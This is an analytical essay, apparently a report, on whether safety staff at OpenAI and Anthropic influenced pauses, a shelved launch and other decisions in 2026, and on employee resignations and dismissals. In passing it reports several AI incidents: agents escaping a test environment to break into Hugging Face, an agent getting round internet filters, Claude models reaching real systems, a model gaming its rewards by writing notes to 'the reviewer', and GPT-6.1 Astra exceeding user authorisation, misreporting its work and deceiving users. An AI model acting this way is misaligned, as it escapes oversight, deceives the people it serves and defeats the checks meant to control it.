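Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its training, but only for two weeks.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, while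 smaller experiments continued.

OpenAI said it paused training mainly because of the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. If the framework caused the pause, that would be evidence that drafting company policy can influence decisions, though slowly.

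However, the attack better explains the two-week pause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. The framework better explains the extra restrictions on Astra, which OpenAI introduced after deciding on 7 August that the model might be at the Critical level. These restrictions did not hold Astra back for long. On 1 September, OpenAI formally placed it at that level, said its safeguards were good enough for release, and planned to make it available soon.

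Outside pressure may also have contributed. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). There is no sign that the government ordered the delay, but OpenAI knew officials were watching.

OpenAI has not said who decided on the pause. Its 2023 draft framework left such decisions to the company's leaders. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the pause to reporters. Safety staff presumably helped measure Astra's hacking abilities, but nothing public shows whether they recommended a pause or whether anyone opposed one.

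To judge how much credit safety staff deserve for the decision, it would help to know what they had asked for before July. OpenAI had been monitoring only the work it considered riskiest, and the chief executive of Hugging Face told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". If safety staff had asked for wider monitoring and managers had refused, then it was the attack that changed the managers' minds. If safety staff had never asked, they may have missed the danger too. If they had already persuaded managers, the attack just sped up the work. Only in this last case would they deserve much credit.

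The new monitoring procedure gives staff more authority than they seem to have had before. OpenAI aims to alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. An agent might therefore continue for an hour, but staff don't have to persuade an executive to stop it. The safety team shares this authority with researchers, and it covers individual training runs and tests, not decisions about whether to release a model.

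OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In 2023 and 2024, managers had refused the Superalignment team's requests for computing power, even though the requests were far below the 20% they had promised the team. The two percentages measure different things, but OpenAI was clearly willing to devote much more computing power to safety after an attack than its safety staff had been able to get by asking.

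The new safeguards did not prevent another incident. In September an agent got round OpenAI's internet filters and used a public chatbot. After this incident, as after the earlier one, the company stopped training its most advanced models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, and it brought in monitoring software designed to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes.

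### Anthropic's pauses before and after its own incidents

On 19 August, in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it disclosed several pauses over the previous month. It had stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models, and had briefly stopped its own tests. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (the sets of tasks on which it trains models) for several weeks.

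Anthropic had strong reasons to pause the testing and training whatever its safety staff said. On 30 July it had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic had begun looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own. Anthropic doesn't say who ordered the pauses or whether anybody objected. By 31 August both kinds of testing had resumed with new protections, as had most of the training.

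The same post describes several more informative decisions from before these incidents. In February Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because it had started to game its rewards. For example, the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. The teams responsible for quality and monitoring rebuilt the system, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before being used for training. The teams flagged more than a tenth of the environments for problems.

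Also in early April, Anthropic's security team "proactively directed a company-wide effort" to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over research and other work where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left their training work to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. (ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the reassignment of the engineers as part of the August response, but Anthropic's account puts it months earlier.)

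Security staff seem to have had real power here, because they directed work that other teams had to put ahead of their own, as well as reporting a weakness. Executives must have approved moving so many engineers, and Anthropic doesn't say how much persuading they needed. The company also had a commercial interest in protecting Mythos, which it thought well-resourced attackers would want to steal. Still, it gave up new features for a while, and it did so before the embarrassment of the July incidents.

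This account comes from a post Anthropic wrote after those incidents, when it wanted to show that it had been taking safety seriously, but Anthropic also admits failures in it. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In its security drive, Anthropic also overlooked tests run by other organisations, which is where the July incidents happened, so security staff can have a lot of influence and still direct it at the wrong problem.

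Most of these pauses came after Anthropic had dropped its pledge, so a company can slow some of its work without such a pledge. But the pauses were short and affected only part of Anthropic's work. The old pledge might have required Anthropic to stop training more powerful models for years, a far greater sacrifice than any it made in the spring or summer.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of Astra that it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the new model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and accurately reporting its work (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that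 the model had also deceived users more often in tests.

This is the year's clearest case of a company abandoning a planned launch after poor results in safety tests. Jain's public role suggests that safety staff did more than report the results, but a head of safety can explain a decision without having made or even recommended it. OpenAI has not said who made the final decision, or whether any executive wanted to release the model anyway. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for what seemed to be a unilateral decision, but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

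OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to release the model. Customers who give an AI system long tasks need to know what it has done, and few want it to use outside services without asking. OpenAI had called the original Astra its "most aligned model to date" four weeks earlier, so users might have noticed that the new version behaved worse. Management might therefore have made the same decision without advice from safety staff.

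*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". OpenAI gave something up by cancelling the launch the day before its annual developer conference, the same day Anthropic released a competing model. But the loss was limited, because OpenAI can still use GPT-6.1 Astra as the basis for further training. It had also added two other models to the GPT-6 family the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

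Legal and political pressure may have mattered too. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Altman had also recently endorsed a slower pace of AI development. Launching a model that had done badly in its safety tests would therefore have been unusually risky for the company. The September training pause is a less likely explanation because, according to the Russian-language site InfoCity (2026), it did not apply to GPT-6.1 Astra.

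### Comparing the causes

The table includes Anthropic's April security drive as a separate case because it came before the summer's incidents.

| Decision in 2026 | Stated reason | Highest known role of safety staff | Who could decide | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February | Unclear tests, politics, safeguards it can't achieve alone | Recommended it and led the drafting | Board approves changes | Competition |
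| Anthropic's security drive, April | Risks growing faster than defences | Directed the work | Not stated | Fear of theft |
| OpenAI pauses training, announced in August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Probably supplied tests | Leadership, under the 2023 draft framework | Publicity, government attention |
| Anthropic halts cyber tests and riskier training, August | Its models' access to real systems | None named | Not stated | Publicity, OpenAI's example |
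| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results on scope and honesty | Supplied tests and explained the decision | Not stated | Weak product, court case, Senate hearing |

How much credit safety staff deserve for a precaution depends heavily on when the company took it. Suppose that after a public break-in, a company would take a precaution 90% of the time without safety staff and 95% of the time with them. In a quiet month, it would take the same precaution 20% of the time without them and 50% of the time with them. With these invented figures, safety staff caused about one in 19 of the precautions taken after a break-in and three in five of those taken in a quiet month. The August pauses are therefore weak evidence of influence, even if safety staff argued hard for both.

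Anthropic's security drive is the strongest evidence that safety staff influence company decisions, because a safety team acted before a public failure forced the company to, and it changed what many other people worked on. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence about a product launch, but OpenAI was under so much outside pressure by then that its safety staff's contribution is harder to judge. The security drive is mostly evidence about security staff, who often want the same thing as management. It is weaker evidence about the influence of a researcher who wants to delay a profitable launch.

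The strongest evidence against the claim is Anthropic's February rewrite. Employees who had relied on the pledge lost their best tool for demanding a costly pause, at the company whose leaders were probably the most sympathetic to them. A defender could still call the rewrite a victory for safety staff, since Karnofsky is one of them, thought the change would reduce risk and got most of what he wanted. But Anthropic had its own reasons to want more freedom and might have made the change without him, and Karnofsky, who is married to the company's president, is not a typical hire.

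No public account of these decisions describes a company giving way after a safety employee objected to an executive's plan to go ahead. Such arguments may well have happened in private, and companies have little reason to publicise them. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes slowed down in 2026, but can't tell how often they did so because safety staff had changed somebody's mind.

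## 2026: resignations, dismissals and collective pressure by employees

Arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic rarely become public, but in 2026 a number of employees spoke out. Some resigned and explained why. Others criticised their company while still working there, and in July more than 1,100 employees signed a joint letter. Not all of them held safety jobs, and some did not complain that managers had ignored them.

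### Departures early in the year

At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI within about a week in February. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) described ethical concerns among safety staff as the common theme, but noted that the exact reasons varied.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, said he had achieved what he wanted there. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes his list: studying why AI models flatter their users, developing and deploying defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and writing one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). His colleague Ethan Perez said this work had been critical to making Anthropic and other companies much safer than they would otherwise have been, according to Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma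 quits Anthropic to study poetry*.

Perez strongly praised Sharma's direct safety work. The praise also suggests that Sharma had some influence, because a researcher usually can't put a safeguard into a product without other teams' consent. Perez rightly compared what happened with what would have happened without Sharma, though people tend to be generous about a departing colleague.

Sharma also wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He described a pressure to set aside what mattered most, which he saw in himself, in the company and in society. He did not tie these worries to a decision he had tried to change. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he said he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to share his letter.

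Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in a New York Times essay that selling advertising in ChatGPT would give the company a reason to manipulate users who had confided their medical fears and relationship problems. OpenAI did not answer a request for comment, according to WSFL's *AI safety shake-up*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned amid a dispute over the company's deal with the Pentagon, though Gizmodo quotes her as saying she had deep respect for Altman and the team. Both cases matter for judging OpenAI, but neither is about safety staff trying to prevent an AI catastrophe.

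Dylan Scandinaro left a safety research job at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, a position OpenAI had advertised in December. VKTR quotes him as saying that AI could cause extreme and even irrecoverable harm, and that there was a lot of work to do and not much time. A count of safety staff leaving Anthropic would include him, but he left for a more senior safety job at a competitor, where he presumably thought he could do some good.

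### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. According to Mint, he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He worked on making models more capable, not on safety, so his resignation is weak evidence about how much influence safety staff have.

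Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". But Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. These statements are compatible, because he objected to the race itself and expected that the pressure to win would make companies cut corners in overseeing their models. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so there may also have been compromises he didn't see.

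His description of how people at the company think is more useful for judging whether safety jobs influence company decisions. He said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, safety staff who ask for a delay must show that a model is dangerous and also persuade colleagues that a competitor won't use the extra time to build something worse.

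Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly. Like Kokotajlo's sacrifice in 2024, this suggests he meant what he wrote, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

Coxon also claimed that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied publicly that he and others there did worry about this. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That period is longer than Coxon's, and the estimate was Hubinger's own. Still, his reply made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy former employee.

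Coxon wanted AI companies to coordinate more and perhaps temporarily stop improving their models' capabilities. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and neither company immediately answered requests for comment, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already called for safeguards, so the posts may have influenced when he announced the bill rather than his decision to write it.

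### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Indian Express. On 3 October The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

Robinson blamed the speed at which OpenAI moved from one launch to the next, and a culture of people who had succeeded through extreme confidence. In his view, such people start by assuming they can solve problems as they arise. He did not blame his colleagues, who he said "work hard, and try to make good choices". Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, with careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's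 mistake could not cause a disaster.

If Robinson is right, hiring more people like his colleagues will not fix the problem, because OpenAI already has careful and capable staff. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his call for two larger changes. He said AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also said that before they build significantly more capable systems, researchers need to develop the science to make sure models will choose safely when nobody is watching.

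Individuals have some room to influence the first of these changes. An engineer who has spent 20 years keeping reactors or aircraft safe might make an unusually large contribution by bringing knowledge that OpenAI lacks, but would still need managers to accept a slower schedule. Safety staff can do the research that the second change requires, but OpenAI would also have to wait for the results, which Robinson evidently did not expect it to do.

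His career is discouraging evidence about two ways of influencing a company. He helped write the company's central safety policy and worked on many reports about its models, yet he concluded that the company was not careful enough. The reports probably gave him little power over launches, because an author can describe a launch accurately without being able to delay it. They are still valuable because they tell outsiders what a company tested and found.

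OpenAI replied that it made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. OpenAI had just cancelled a launch over poor safety results, which gives its reply some support. But its August pause followed an attack by its own agents, and Robinson thought that learning from failures of this kind had become too dangerous.

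The disagreement is partly about whether a company can plan for these failures in advance. OpenAI releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. A defender could say that some problems appear only when millions of people use a model, and that nuclear engineers can plan more thoroughly because they understand reactors better than anyone understands AI. Robinson would probably agree that AI is less well understood and treat that as a reason to wait.

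Mint also notes that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, had left earlier. He and Robinson both had long experience of the company's safety process, so their successors will have to rebuild some of the relationships they need to persuade others.

### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

On 1 October, two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Some of it concerned work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

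In the previous weeks, all three had posted about the dangers of AI. On 10 September Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that it allowed him to say so. Wang stressed the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself.

After OpenAI fired them, the three published a letter to its board members and several of its safety committees. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives their side. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models easy to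 monitor. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October, denying that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that they would not debate individual employment matters in public, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*, a BBC report, says the BBC understood that OpenAI had dismissed the three over their handling of information, not for speaking out.

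Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The timing isn't enough, because OpenAI dismissed them three weeks after they criticised AI companies in public, but an investigation involving METR had also just given staff more occasions to share sensitive material. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling such material, some of which could help hackers, but also an interest in controlling what an outside investigator learns about its failures.

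Both sides could be partly right. An employee might break a real rule because they think an evaluator needs to know something, and the company might punish the breach whatever the employee's opinions. Even so, safety staff who are unsure what they may tell METR will probably tell it less. The three researchers also feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

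In the letter, the former OpenAI researchers also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models. OpenAI replied publicly, but mostly restated plans it already had. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. It also agreed that keeping models easy to monitor required a commitment from the whole industry, including itself.

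### The July letter and Amodei's essay

The largest joint effort of the year was *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter. Its 1,100 signatories appealed to government, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The 2024 "right to warn" letter had asked the companies themselves to change. Signing a letter that your employer supports takes much less courage than asking your employer to change, so the signatures don't show that all 1,100 people would have opposed their managers.

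However, legislators may listen more closely when a company's managers and staff want the same thing, and a law could bind the competitors each company cites as its reason for not slowing down alone. The letter is therefore a reasonable way to influence governments, but it is weak evidence that employees can influence their own company, because a company can endorse a request to government without giving up anything itself.

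On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Business Standard reports that Altman and others in the industry endorsed the plan. Letting evaluators in does not by itself slow development, though they may discover problems that lead to a delay.

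Coxon's resignation may have pushed Amodei into writing the essay, but the evidence is circumstantial. The dates fit, current employees were agreeing with Coxon in public, and a chief executive who depends on scarce researchers has reason to reassure them.

But the ideas were already being discussed. In July, Anthropic had endorsed a letter with nearly the same title. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said by 9 September that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules for all companies. The summer's security incidents could have prompted both Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay without either causing the other. Amodei may also have needed more than four days to work out a commitment to let evaluators into the company.

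The short gap between Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay is weak evidence that the posts influenced it. If Amodei had been equally likely to publish on any day in September, the chance of his publishing in the four days after the posts would have been 4 in 30, or about 13%. Coincidences this likely are common, especially in a month with so much AI news. A draft from before 8 September would show that Coxon did not cause the essay, although he could still have affected its timing or tone. If someone who worked on the essay said that Anthropic wrote it in response to Coxon, that would be much better evidence of influence than the dates.

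### Working quietly, acting together and leaving

The table compares the ways employees tried to influence company decisions in 2026. Its last column lists what the companies did afterwards, which may have had other causes.

| Approach | Example | Job afterwards | Company's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working quietly | Sharma's defences against bioterrorism | Kept until he chose to leave | Put them into its products |
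| Criticising in public while employed | Hubinger, Korbak, Balesni | Hubinger was still at Anthropic in September; OpenAI fired the other two | No known change |
| Signing a joint letter | *Pacing the Frontier* | Compatible with staying | Endorsed the letter |
| Resigning in public | Coxon, Robinson | Given up | OpenAI defended its record |

Quiet work produced the clearest result here, but it was the kind of result companies find easiest to accept, because a safeguard against bioterrorism lets a company keep selling its model. Sharma's case doesn't show whether quiet persuasion would work on a decision that required the company to give up a launch.

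An employee who criticises the company in public without leaving keeps access to colleagues and can still threaten to resign. Hubinger also showed that a person can both defend Anthropic's policies, as he did in February, and speak frankly about the danger of its technology. Such candour is useful to the public, but it puts little pressure on a company whose leaders already say that AI could be catastrophic, because they can agree with the warning and carry on.

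Acting together spreads the risk of retaliation, but one more name on a letter with 1,100 signatures adds only about 0.09% to the total. The employees who brought Altman back in 2023 had far more power because they were threatening to leave. A comparable threat over safety would need many researchers to say which decision they wanted and to be ready to resign over it. A conditional pledge might help, with each person promising to resign only if, say, 200 others did too. Nobody would then have to leave alone, though a company could still weaken the group by making concessions to its most valuable members.

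Coxon appealed to his former colleagues' consciences and asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. When a single employee resigns, the main effects on the company are the loss of that employee and some embarrassment.

Embarrassment may influence both companies more than usual while they prepare to go public. Fortune points out that they will have to disclose risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. Public warnings by current and former researchers make such risks harder to leave out. But disclosing a risk does not oblige a company to reduce it, and investors who buy the shares anyway will mostly want the company to grow.

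### The credibility of having worked inside

People listened to Coxon partly because he had worked on the technology he was warning about. Unlike an outsider calling the race reckless, he could describe from experience how colleagues talked about OpenAI and China, and could say that models recognising a test had become "a daily fact" of the work. Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's launches carries weight because he had worked on 12 of them. Working at a frontier AI company can therefore make a person a more credible critic of it later. This credibility is a form of career capital that recruiters have an obvious reason not to mention.

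It does not require having had influence inside the company, and an employee who lost every argument there may have more to tell the public than one who won a few. It does not require a safety job either, as Coxon's case shows, but safety staff are more likely to know how a company tests its models and what it does with the results. They are also more likely to know things they can't legally reveal.

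However, employees who resign can't count on public attention. Sharma was surprised by how much his farewell received, and many departures get none. Warnings may also lose their effect as they become more common, and the next person to leave will need to be better known or have something new to report. Robinson wrote that resigning from OpenAI had become "something of a cliché" and that he was joining a parade of former colleagues.

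People outside a company can also be credible witnesses. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack in detail without its staff having to join OpenAI, and Robinson himself wanted AI companies to learn from experts in other fields. But METR needs a company to let it in, and Korbak's dismissal may make employees more careful about helping METR. Former employees already know how their company works, but within a year or two that knowledge may be well out of date.

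Someone who takes a job mainly to become a credible critic also has to do the job in the meantime. A safety researcher may do useful research during that time. But Coxon spent three years on work that made models more capable before publicly warning about their growing capabilities.
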